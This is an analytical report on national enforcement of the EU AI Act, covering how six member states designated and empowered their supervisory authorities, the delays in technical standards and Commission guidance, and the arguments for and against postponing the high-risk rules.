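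CMS describes the Act's procedure for settling some of these disagreements. If a national authority restricts a system, the Commission or an authority in another country can object. The Commission then consults the authority and the company and decides whether the measure was justified. The procedure starts only after an authority has acted, so it doesn't help when a country never opens a case.

Recital 4 of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) stresses that the Commission and national authorities should avoid overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and "divergent enforcement", but it creates no new body to ensure this.

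#### The European AI Board

Most of the coordination takes place in the European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The European Commission provides its secretariat. The Board gives advice, shares expertise and promotes consistent application of the Act, but it cannot order a national authority to investigate or a government to hire staff.

The AI Board has a standing sub-group for market surveillance authorities. In a letter of 28 July 2025, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups*, the European Commission asked governments to nominate the sub-group's members by 15 September. Many governments had not yet designated the authorities it was meant to bring together.

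Market surveillance was on the agenda again at the Board's ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reports that members discussed cooperation between the authorities and arrangements for assessing systems before sale. They also considered a programme to place staff from national market surveillance authorities temporarily at the EDPS. Such exchanges could spread practical knowledge, but they would also take people from authorities that may already be short of staff. The article mentions no decision.

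At the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November, governments presented their experience of applying the bans, setting up regulatory sandboxes and appointing market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The deadline for appointing these authorities had passed more than 15 months earlier.

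## Enforcement in individual countries

Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Ireland and France together have more than 60% of the EU's population. Of these six, only Italy and Ireland had designated their AI Act authorities in law by March 2026, and both still had to pass legislation on those authorities' powers. Germany is the only one of the six known to have passed a law that lets its authorities fine companies under the Act.

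Any cases opened by December 2026 would have to concern the bans, the transparency duties or the other general rules, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

### Germany

In March 2026 Germany had not yet passed its bill into law. The federal government had adopted the bill in February, about six months after the EU deadline for designating authorities. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, held a hearing on the bill on 23 March.

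Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance*, a web page from before the law, explains that German authorities already checked products such as medical devices and radio equipment. They were also to check AI in these products unless a new federal government or parliament decided otherwise. But Germany had no market surveillance structures for Annex III areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

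#### Who supervises what

The bill made the Bundesnetzagentur the default authority, with several exceptions. Technology's Legal Edge (2026), a legal blog, lists them:

- Existing product authorities supervise AI in the products they already check.
- BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI connected to regulated financial activities, such as lending by banks.
- The media authorities of the federal states supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
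- Each state chooses the authority that supervises AI used by its own public bodies.

Which authority supervises a CV-sorting tool therefore depends partly on who uses it. The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible if a private company screens applicants with it, but a state authority is responsible if a state ministry does.

The bill created an independent three-member chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems used in these areas. The chamber reports to the Bundestag every year. It does not review individual decisions to use the systems, such as a judge's permission for live facial recognition.

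The AI Act would also have allowed Germany to give this work to data protection authorities, as the state authorities had wanted. The government decided against this, saying that the authorities might interpret the law differently, responsibility would be fragmented, and they would compete with each other for scarce AI specialists.

The bill let authorities investigate by accessing systems remotely, hiring outside experts and inspecting premises without warning. The government also expected them to buy products anonymously for testing.

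The bill added national fines of up to €50,000 for breaches that the AI Act's own penalty article does not cover, such as failing to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights or failing to explain a decision to the person affected. Both duties depend on the postponed high-risk rules, so these fines have no practical use before December 2027.

#### Criticism at the hearing

Kilian, one of the experts at the hearing, doubted that the Bundesnetzagentur would have enough staff. The bill provided for 43 posts, about 33 of them for specialist work and the rest for general administration (Kilian, 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*). Kilian is on the board of the KI Bundesverband, which represents more than 650 AI companies and experts.

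Kilian wanted the government to calculate staffing from the number of high-risk systems on the market and the time each case would take. According to surveys Kilian cited, 20–40% of the AI systems that companies use could be high-risk. Two of the three sources date from 2022 and 2023, before the Act was final, and one is a survey by Kilian's own association, so the range is uncertain. But Kilian's criticism of the method holds even if the true share is much lower, because nobody can judge whether 43 posts are enough without estimating the work.

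Kilian also compared the agency with its Spanish counterpart, AESIA, which had about 55 staff for a somewhat narrower role and a much smaller AI industry. A month later, AESIA's director put the number at almost 40. The German government planned to evaluate the Bundesnetzagentur's needs later and adjust staffing if necessary. Kilian wanted the law to let the number of posts grow without a new budget negotiation each time.

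A second criticism was that a company selling AI to schools or police forces across Germany might face different demands from each federal state's authority, and that the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance would not bind any of them. Kilian proposed that one authority, usually the Bundesnetzagentur, should draft a common interpretation and that state authorities should have to explain any departure from it.

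The Bundestag published a parliamentary paper that appears to be the opinion of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The paper, too, criticised the bill for creating duplicate structures, and it asked the federal government to use the flexibility in the AI Act to keep the states' costs down. So some of the pressure for central supervision seems to have come from the states.

Kilian's third objection concerned appeals. Under the bill, a company that appeals against an order from BaFin, or from the authorities for medical devices and radio equipment, must still obey the order in the meantime. Kilian warned that this could bankrupt a company with only one product and wanted to limit the rule to proven serious dangers. If appeals suspended orders, however, a bank could keep using a faulty credit scoring tool until the court case ended.

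Kilian welcomed the independent chamber. Police and border agencies use AI themselves, so they may have an interest in weak oversight of it.

These criticisms represent the view of companies that the law would regulate. According to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026), the committee also invited Klaus Müller, the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, and Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated decisions.

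#### From bill to law

The Bundestag's digital committee issued its recommendation on 10 June. The Bundestag planned to pass the bill the next evening, according to the industry association Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). The law is dated 28 July and took effect the following day, less than six months after the government adopted the bill.

*Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a dossier on AI laws by the documentation service of Spain's Congreso de los Diputados, adds that the German law sets penalties. It also cites the digital committee's report as evidence that the law already took account of the delay in the Digital Omnibus, which the EU had not yet adopted.

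The Bundesnetzagentur announced that it would supervise AI in areas such as worker management, education and critical infrastructure, and handle complaints about breaches of the Act. It also runs a centre that helps other German authorities with complex decisions and coordinates their work. Germany's states can delegate their supervision of AI to the Bundesnetzagentur. If many did, supervision would be less fragmented.

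It is unclear how many of the 43 planned posts the agency had filled by December 2026, or whether it had opened any cases.

### The Netherlands

In March 2026 the Netherlands had neither a law nor a published bill. The cabinet had promised parliament in September 2025 to report once it had decided how to organise supervision. It reported on 20 April 2026 and opened a six-week public consultation on a draft law.

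The Dutch cabinet's letter, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), divides enforcement among ten market surveillance authorities.

| Intended authority | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| AP (data protection) | Most Annex III areas, including hiring and education; nearly all bans; transparency duties |
| RDI (digital infrastructure) | Critical infrastructure; radio equipment; single point of contact |
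| ILT (transport and environment) | Critical infrastructure; products such as cableways and pleasure craft |
| AFM and DNB (financial markets and central bank) | AI in financial services |
| NVWA (food and consumer products) | Toys and gas appliances; protective equipment for consumers |
| NLA (labour inspectorate) | Lifts and pressure equipment; protective equipment for professional use |
| IGJ (health care) | Medical devices |
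| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI in most courts |
| Chair of the Council of State's administrative law division | AI in that division |

#### The split between the AP and the RDI

The AP would have the larger supervisory role, and the RDI would be the contact for the public and the Commission. They would jointly coordinate the other eight authorities. A question about a CV sorter might therefore go to the RDI, but the AP would investigate the tool.

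The cabinet used existing supervisors in sectors that had one. It gave the AP most of the remaining areas so that several smaller supervisors would not each have to build up AI expertise. An exception is that the AFM would enforce the bans on using AI to manipulate customers or exploit their vulnerabilities when financial institutions break them, since it already acts against similar conduct under financial law.

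The AP would keep its AI supervision separate from its privacy supervision. One board member would be responsible for AI and would have to agree to every decision about it.

This design largely follows advice that the AP and the RDI prepared after consulting the other supervisors. The two bodies that wrote the advice therefore get the biggest roles, although they also had the most experience with the subject.

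#### Why the law was late, according to the cabinet

The Dutch cabinet wrote that it had chosen to design the supervision carefully, accepting that the national law would probably take effect later than the AI Act requires. It mentioned in passing that the EU negotiations would probably postpone some of the Act's dates. It pointed out that companies' duties under the Act apply directly, with or without a national law.

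This last point is legally correct but offers little protection, because until the Dutch law takes effect, no Dutch authority can use the AI Act's powers against a company that ignores a ban.

Money was another obstacle. The intended authorities were still working out what their new tasks would cost, and the cabinet had not decided whether to provide extra funds or have them cut back on other work. The cabinet would submit the bill to parliament only once it had found money for all the costs.

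#### Questions from parliament

Five parties asked the government about the plan in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*. They broadly accepted the reasons for using existing supervisors but worried about the consequences:

- The liberal VVD asked why the cabinet wanted to spread supervision so widely and whether the Commission might start infringement proceedings over the late law.
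- PRO, a left-wing party, called lateness a pattern in how the cabinet implements digital laws, and thought it unrealistic to expect the work to cost supervisors little extra.
- The Christian Democratic CDA doubted that the AP could handle such a broad role in addition to its existing work.
- The right-wing JA21 asked which powers supervisors had in the meantime and how the government would prevent an enforcement gap.
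- The centrist D66 asked whether the authorities had enough technical expertise.

It is unclear how far the Dutch bill had got by December 2026. The consultation ended only in early June, and the cabinet then still had to revise the text, obtain the Council of State's opinion, secure funding and get the bill through both chambers of parliament. Germany needed more than five months to get from a finished government bill to a law in force, so a Dutch law by the end of 2026 would have required unusual speed.

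### Spain

The Spanish government adopted the statute of its specialised AI agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), in August 2023. The agency opened in A Coruña in February 2025. In March 2026 it had staff and was doing practical work, but the government had not yet sent parliament the bill that would define the agency's powers to impose penalties.

#### Whether AESIA could fine companies

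Sources disagree about AESIA's powers. According to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026), the agency has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million.

The preamble to the Spanish government's bill, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, June 2026), states that only a law can define infringements, grade penalties and give authorities the power to impose them. The bill would do all three for the AI Act.

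AESIA's earlier legal basis does not supply the missing penalties. Its statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law, and it predates the AI Act by almost a year. The decree's preamble, in the official gazette BOE (2023), refers to two laws from 2021 and 2022 that provided for the agency's creation. Those laws also predate the Act, so they could not have set out penalties for breaching it.

El Plural may have taken its date and figure from the AI Act itself. The Act's article on penalties began to apply in August 2025, and €35 million is the fixed maximum fine for banned practices (large companies can face more, based on their turnover). But that article requires member states to make their own penalty rules, and Spain was still doing so.

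AESIA therefore probably could not fine anyone under the AI Act while the bill was pending. The preamble is the government's interpretation, not a court ruling, but a government has little reason to understate its own agency's powers.

It is less certain whether AESIA could already order a company to correct or withdraw a system. EU law gives such powers to market surveillance authorities, but the bill also contained Spain's formal designation of those authorities. A company that received an order before the bill passed would have had good grounds to challenge it.

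#### What AESIA did in the meantime

AESIA's director, Alberto Gago, told a parliamentary committee on 30 April 2026 that the agency had almost 40 staff, including engineers, philosophers and linguists, and was recruiting 19 more (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). Kilian's figure of 55 may have included unfilled posts.

Over the previous year, AESIA had answered more than 700 enquiries from companies and the public, published 16 guides to the Act's requirements and run a regulatory sandbox. Dutch supervisors said they could not provide this kind of help because they lacked both money and a law. A company making software to sort CVs could get practical advice in Spain, although nobody there could fine it.

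Gago told the committee that AESIA had not detected any banned AI practice in Spain and concluded that companies were obeying the law. That conclusion does not follow, because AESIA might not detect an employer that secretly used software to read its workers' emotions. The agency found possible breaches through enquiries, news reports and its own research into systems that organisations had announced. A member of parliament from the left-wing alliance Sumar had asked how the agency could be so categorical.

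AESIA's most concrete investigation concerned Grok, the family of AI models built into the social network X. The agency was working with Spain's Women's Institute to run technical tests on the models and examine the situation of women and girls on X. It planned to send the results to the Commission for the Commission's own investigations. AESIA could gather evidence even though it lacked the power to fine, but the investigation was not a Spanish penalty case.

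#### The bill and its budget

The cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to parliament, as the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) announced. The bill would make AESIA the market surveillance authority wherever it does not name another body:

- The data protection agency, AEPD, would supervise AI in border management and systems for biometric identification and categorisation.
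- The judiciary's governing council would supervise AI in the justice system.
- Existing authorities would supervise AI in regulated products.
- In finance, the Bank of Spain, the securities regulator and the insurance supervisor would be responsible, according to La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), the government's presentation of the bill.

If one of the product authorities lacked resources, AESIA could temporarily take over its work. Anyone could complain through AESIA, but complaining would not make them a party to any penalty proceedings. Public bodies that broke the rules would get a warning and orders to correct the problem, not a fine.

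The Spanish government had expected an earlier draft to cost nothing, because AESIA already had staff and other authorities could make agreements with it for technical help. In its legal opinion on the draft, AEPD (2026) replied that this breached the AI Act's requirement to give authorities adequate resources. It argued that technical help would not cover tasks such as handling complaints, recording incidents and warning the public. The AEPD also objected that depending on another agency would undermine its independence.

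The AEPD estimated that its new AI division would cost €3 million and need 31 posts plus seven support posts. It then asked for another €450,000 and seven more posts because the later draft gave it extra tasks. That makes 45 posts, slightly more than the German government planned for all of the Bundesnetzagentur's AI work. The AEPD's estimate may be too high, since it was asking for money for itself, but the German plan may also be too small, especially as Germany is the larger country.

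Spain's parliament set a deadline of 30 June for amendments to the bill, and the Spanish dossier described it as still pending in August. Unless parliament passed the bill in the autumn, AESIA could not fine companies in December 2026.

### Italy

Italy passed its AI law, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, less than two months after the deadline for designating authorities. This put it ahead of Germany, Spain and France in the designation counts.

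But Law 132 is largely a framework law that sets out principles for using AI and authorises the government to adapt other Italian rules to the AI Act by decree. In March 2026 the main decree did not yet exist. The government approved a draft on 10 June and on 3 July sent it to both chambers of parliament for an opinion, according to the Congreso de los Diputados dossier.

The draft decree's title refers to the "powers of the national authorities" and to AI in training. This suggests that Italy chose its supervisors well before it settled what they could do. It is unclear how far the national cybersecurity agency could inspect AI systems or impose penalties before the decree took effect, or how many staff it had for this work.

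### Ireland

Ireland was one of the few countries to designate its authorities before the deadline. It did so in July 2025 through regulations, which do not need to go through parliament as a bill. The regulations named the market surveillance authorities, the notifying authorities and the single point of contact, and were still the legal basis in March 2026.

The government introduced a fuller law, the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, only on 24 June 2026. The Spanish dossier lists its main aims:

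- to set up the AI Office of Ireland as an independent body;
- to give the authorities responsibility for supervision;
- to make rules for cooperation and information sharing between them;
- to set penalties for breaches.

Ireland had planned to have its central office in place by August 2026, but the bill was still going through parliament that month, so the many sector authorities had no coordinating body.

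The bill's penalties also cast doubt on the government's September 2025 statement that Ireland was fully ready to enforce the rules. Irish authorities may have had some powers under older product laws, but the government evidently thought it needed a new law to penalise breaches of the AI Act.

### France

In March 2026 France had announced its plan for 17 market surveillance authorities but had not passed a law to put it into effect.

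The legislation is part of a much larger bill adapting French law to EU rules on subjects from energy and transport to farming and fishing. The Senate had passed the bill at first reading by the summer, and it was still going through parliament in August 2026, according to the Spanish dossier. Most of the articles on AI come from the Senate's version. They amend several existing laws, including the consumer code and a 2004 law on the digital economy.

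One article of the bill would authorise the government to adopt any further measures the AI Act requires. France may therefore need a second step after parliament passes it, as Italy did after its framework law. Until these rules exist, a French authority that found a banned system on the market would at best have an uncertain basis for fining the company.

### How the six countries compare

| Country | Position in March 2026 | Latest confirmed position | Power to fine under the AI Act | Staff and money | Known cases |
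|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bill in parliament | Law in force | Since 29 July 2026 | 43 posts planned for the Bundesnetzagentur | Unknown |
| Netherlands | No published bill | Draft law in public consultation from April 2026 | None until the law takes effect | Undecided in April 2026 | None possible under the Act without the law |
| Spain | AESIA at work, bill not yet in parliament | Bill in parliament in August 2026 | None until the law takes effect | Almost 40 staff at AESIA, 19 more planned; AEPD wanted about €3.5 million | Tests on Grok for the Commission; no banned practice detected by April 2026 |
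| Italy | Framework law in force | Draft decree in parliament in July 2026 | Unclear while the decree was pending | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ireland | Authorities designated by regulations | Bill in parliament in August 2026 | Apparently none until the bill passes | Unknown | Unknown |
| France | Authorities announced | Bill in parliament in August 2026 | Apparently none until the bill passes | Unknown | Unknown |

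Countries that designated their authorities early did not always gain enforcement powers early. Germany gave its authorities the power to fine when it designated them. Ireland had named its authorities a year earlier but was still debating penalties when Germany's law took effect. Spain had the most experienced AI agency of the six but could not fine anyone.

### Why the countries were late

**Choosing the authorities** is a documented cause of delay in the Netherlands, where the cabinet said it had put careful design ahead of the deadline. Pinto's study found that France struggled to divide the powers among existing bodies. In Germany, the state data protection authorities opposed the plan, but the documents do not show how much delay the dispute caused. Spain had created its main authority in 2023, so the lack of a suitable body can't explain the country's delay.

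The time needed to pass legislation mattered in all six countries, but the evidence for this varies. Germany's early election is a documented cause of delay. The preamble to Spain's bill explains why the country needed a law before it could impose penalties, but not why the government took until May 2026 to send one to parliament. Ireland could designate authorities quickly by regulation, but it needed a bill to set up its AI office and penalties. In Italy and France, the government still has to write further rules after parliament authorises it to.

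A lack of money is a documented obstacle only in the Netherlands, where the cabinet would not submit the bill until it had found the funding. The AEPD's complaint shows that funding was disputed in Spain too, but not that the dispute delayed the bill, which the government sent to parliament within months of the AEPD's opinion. A lack of money may also have been an obstacle in Italy, Ireland and France, but this is undocumented.

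**Waiting for the EU to postpone the rules** is not documented as a main cause in any of the six countries. It cannot easily explain why governments missed the August 2025 deadline, because the Commission proposed the delay more than three months later. The expected delay could have reduced the pressure on them afterwards. The Dutch cabinet mentioned it when accepting that its law would be late, but gave careful design as the reason. Germany, Spain and Ireland all moved their bills forward in June 2026, after the EU institutions had agreed on the delay but before it became law.

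## The case for delay and the supervisors' answer

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not properly follow the high-risk rules in August 2026 and authorities could not properly enforce them. The European standards were unfinished, the Commission's guidance was late, and many countries had no authorities or certifiers in place. The supervisors and rights bodies mostly accepted these facts but disagreed with supporters about whether they justified postponing companies' duties.

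The Commission made a more modest claim than industry did. It wrote in its November 2025 proposal that the gaps risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs" and slowing innovation. A recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives a similar reason, a compliance burden "heavier than expected". DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an association of technology companies, wrote in *AI omnibus* in February that compliance was "not realistically possible". The difference matters because a duty that is expensive to meet can still protect people.

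### Unfinished standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it in June 2025. The new deadline was August 2025 according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, but August 2026 according to CEN-CENELEC's slides, and the organisations missed both dates.

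CEN and CENELEC had tried to work faster. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they said they would skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft went well. Comments from that consultation would wait for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

The first standard to come out, EN 18286, covers only one of the provider's duties, the quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything".

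According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gives companies a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has checked that it reflects the Act and published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

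*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the other main standards as drafts in July. On 21 October the European Parliamentary Research Service still described all of them as under development.

| Subject | Standard | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Presumption of compliance since 14 October 2026 |
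| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft out for consultation in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out for consultation in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality of data sets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

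CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* give the consultation dates. The January date comes from a catalogue entry, and earlier dates have slipped.

In January 2026 CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards might not arrive until April 2027. If they do arrive then, and the Commission again takes three months to check them, companies will have them only four or five months before the Annex III rules start, rather than the six months the Commission originally proposed. So even the longer timetable may be tight, which is presumably why the Commission was also drafting guidelines to use if the standards were late.

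Drafting the standards faster could also make the process harder for outsiders to follow. In November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The public has an interest in how CEN-CENELEC writes the standards because they will strongly influence what counts as adequate accuracy or oversight in practice.

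### Late guidance

Article 6 of the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, as Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* (2026) reported. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, three and a half months late and 75 days before the rules were originally due to start.

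The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, according to the law firm William Fry's summary, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Under the original timetable, companies would therefore have had at most a few weeks with a final version before the rules applied.

The general principles section of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also promises separate guidelines on what providers and deployers must do.

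The classification guidelines still appear to be a draft in December 2026. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), published in EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter for companies, gave the end of the year as the target for the final version. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had also published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that certain deployers must carry out, and would take comments until 15 January 2027.

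The Commission had announced about a dozen sets of guidance in its proposal. One concerns substantial modifications and could affect when older systems lose their exemption from the high-risk rules.

The late guidance matters most in borderline cases, such as software that only reformats job applications. A CV sorter is a clearer case, so its provider hardly needs the guidance.

The Commission was also responsible for the missing guidance that it cited as a reason for delay in November 2025. At that point, it still had more than ten weeks to publish the classification guidelines on time.

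### Missing authorities and certifiers

By mid-June 2026, only nine member states had designated both types of authority. This supports the claim that enforcement would have been poor in August. It is much weaker evidence of whether companies could comply, since a provider can test its training data for bias without an authority, although it may have no official body to ask for advice.

The shortage of certifiers affects fewer systems than the general argument implies. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products. Annex I systems need an outside assessment, but the rules for them were not due to apply until August 2027.

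Biometric systems are the exception because, under Article 43 of the 2024 Act, providers can assess them internally only by following harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, providers generally need an outside body to do the assessment. A provider with no standard to follow and no approved outside body might have had no lawful way to sell a new system in August 2026, so "not realistically possible" may have been accurate for this group.

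### What supporters of the delay wanted

#### The Commission

The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were "technical in nature" and there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. It relied mainly on its own analysis, alongside several consultations, one of which drew 513 responses. It estimated that the whole proposal, which covers much more than the delay, would save €297–433 million.

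The Commission could have compared fixed dates with movable ones, or a full delay with a delay of only the duties that most needed standards. Under the Act, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Legislators could also have taken this approach for Annex III systems, with duties from August 2026 and fines later.

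The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not change which systems the Act regulates or the substantive requirements for them. This reasoning leaves out the people affected by systems during the delay and the additional systems that the delay exempts.

#### Industry

DIGITALEUROPE wanted legislators to pass the delay as a separate law. It feared that combining a deadline with other amendments would force legislators to choose "urgency over quality". On 12 March nearly 50 business associations repeated the request in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They noted that the Parliament had approved a separate delay of sustainability rules in April 2025, after the Commission proposed it in February.

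The associations also cited two estimates of what a small or medium-sized company would pay to bring a high-risk system into line with the Act:

- up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards, from the Commission's original impact assessment;
- €600,000 at first, including certification and staff, from a 2025 study that the German AI Association helped to publish.

The larger estimate includes more than €200,000 for outside certification, which a company that makes CV sorters would not normally need. Both figures mostly measure the cost of the requirements, which companies will have to pay in 2027 or 2028 anyway, so they are a better argument for easing the rules than for delaying them.

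The larger industry associations wanted lighter rules as well as more time. DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to remove registration requirements and provisions on access to source code where it thought they added burden without improving safety. It also wanted a clause protecting existing systems to appear in the Act's articles instead of its recitals.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance made a narrower case in *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter from smaller technology firms. It argued that large companies can pay lawyers to deal with uncertainty, while small ones must guess what compliance means or stop developing products. It asked for a delay until at least August 2027, and until at least six months after standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes were ready.

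The alliance's distinction between large and small firms is convincing, but its figure of 15 published standards out of 45 needs careful reading. Portail Qualité counted 18 published documents in July 2026, including a report on environmental sustainability and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. None of them gave companies a presumption of compliance with the high-risk rules before October.

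Banks also welcomed the delay, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. But the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems and still called the changes "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, they only gave Brussels more time.

#### Governments

In December 2025, *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that several governments supported a pause but found the Commission's design unpredictable and short of clear criteria. Some asked what would happen if the standards were still missing when the delay ended. The adopted law does not resolve this, since the rules will start on the fixed dates whether or not the standards are ready.

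An internal paper shows how one government weighed the compromise. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* (2026), dated 5 March, officials advised their minister on the text that the Council was about to agree. They judged that it had moved towards the Dutch position on all four of the cabinet's main concerns:

- Member states broadly supported keeping the registration duty for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk.
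- There was enough support for limiting the use of sensitive personal data to what is strictly necessary to detect, correct and prevent harmful bias.
- Member states broadly supported fixed start dates.
- The text had also improved on staff knowledge of AI, with recommendations and non-binding joint objectives.

The Dutch cabinet had wanted a shorter delay for Annex III systems but found too little support in the Council. It was still positive about the overall result. The officials expected the Netherlands would have to abstain because the Senate had reserved its position. They proposed asking the Senate to lift that reservation so that the cabinet could support the text.

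The Dutch government had no AI Act authorities in place but still preferred a shorter delay. The officials did not explain why. The paper shows that the Netherlands accepted a longer delay than it wanted in return for gains elsewhere in the package.

### Speeding up instead of postponing

The AP wanted to speed up the late preparations. Germany showed this was possible even in 2026, when its law took effect four days before the high-risk rules would have started.

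A new law does not immediately provide trained investigators, though, and most countries were further behind. A March appeal to hurry could have improved enforcement in some countries by August, but not in all 27.

The appeal also does little to address the late standards, because CEN-CENELEC had already cut a step from its procedure and still finished only one standard on time. Cutting more steps would have meant less checking of texts that companies may follow for years.

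But governments and companies could have both prepared faster and accepted a delay. The AP's argument is strongest as a criticism of governments, which missed their own deadline and then helped pass a law that gave companies more time, partly because of that missed deadline.

### Complying without standards

Equinet and ENNHRI had pointed out that harmonised standards are voluntary. Smith, who writes an AI newsletter, says complying without them is possible but "more complex and costly".

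Companies would have had some international standards to work from. Portail Qualité lists those already available on data quality, unwanted bias, the robustness of neural networks and AI management systems. These don't give a presumption of compliance with the Act, but a provider can use them to choose a method and explain it to an authority.

Some duties hardly depend on standards, which supports the EDPB and EDPS's suggestion to keep the original dates for part of the rules. For example, a provider of a CV sorter can already keep logs, and an employer can assign a trained recruiter to check the rankings. Without a standard, it is harder to decide how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable.

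The lack of standards therefore supports postponing some duties, or being lenient about fines at first. It is a weaker reason for postponing nearly everything, including the employer's duty to tell applicants about the tool.

### Whether companies and governments kept preparing

The AP also feared that a delay would reduce the pressure to prepare. The first months after July 2026 provide some evidence about governments and EU institutions, but very little about companies.

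Official work on the Act continued. Germany's authorities gained their powers, while other governments still had bills in parliament. The Commission gave legal effect to the first standard. Uuk reported that it also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test its template for fundamental rights assessments.

This is evidence against the stronger fear that preparation would stop, but it does not show that the delay helped. Much of the work had begun before the delay, and governments might have moved faster if the August deadline had stayed in place.

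It is unclear whether companies slowed their preparations after the delay. Industry groups' statements welcoming the delay don't show whether they did, because a company can welcome extra time and still use it well. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same companies about their preparations before and after the delay, and report the results for providers and employers separately.

A provider that plans to launch a hiring tool in 2028 has good reason to use the delay to prepare, but one that can launch in 2027 may gain an exemption instead.

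### Would the August 2026 date have controlled the risks?

Any judgment of the delay depends on what it is compared with. Supporters could point out that most countries could not enforce the rules properly. Opponents could reply that duties have some value even when few authorities enforce them. The table compares three outcomes for a person who applies in autumn 2026 for a job with a private employer that uses a CV sorter first put on sale that September.

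| | Rules in force and enforced | Rules in force but barely enforced | Rules not in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Must test for bias and document the results; expects checks | Has the same duties but little fear of a check | Has no high-risk duties |
| Applicant's information | Employer must disclose the tool and explain its role on request | Has the same rights but little official help if the employer refuses | Depends mainly on privacy law |
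| Outside scrutiny | Authority can obtain the file and order corrections | Equality body may obtain the file; authority may act later | Other authorities can act only under their own laws |
| Same tool in 2029 | Covered | Covered | Exempt unless its design has changed significantly |

If authorities enforced the rules, the applicant would have a realistic chance of getting a faulty tool corrected without having to prove on their own how the software works. An authority could still miss the fault, and the applicant might still not get the job.

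With little enforcement, the applicant would depend more on the employer's good faith. Careless companies could save money by not complying while their careful competitors paid to comply, which is a real drawback of starting rules too early. The applicant would still have a right to an explanation, and might be able to rely on it in court, depending on national law. Equality bodies could also have used the original Article 77 to ask the provider for its documents, so there would have been some scrutiny even where no market surveillance authority existed.

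During the delay, privacy and equality law still protects the applicant. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission calls existing law "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI. Its example is that people may find it hard to learn whether they were unfairly disadvantaged in a hiring decision or an application for public benefits.

Under the original timetable, a public body would have had to assess a new system's effect on fundamental rights before using it on people who apply for benefits. Now the body can start using such a system before December 2027 without that assessment, and the system may not have to comply until August 2030.

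Keeping the August 2026 date would not have brought the risks under control that autumn, because there would have been little enforcement in most countries. The 2024 Act also exempted systems sold before August 2026, so many applicants would still have faced older tools that the rules did not cover.

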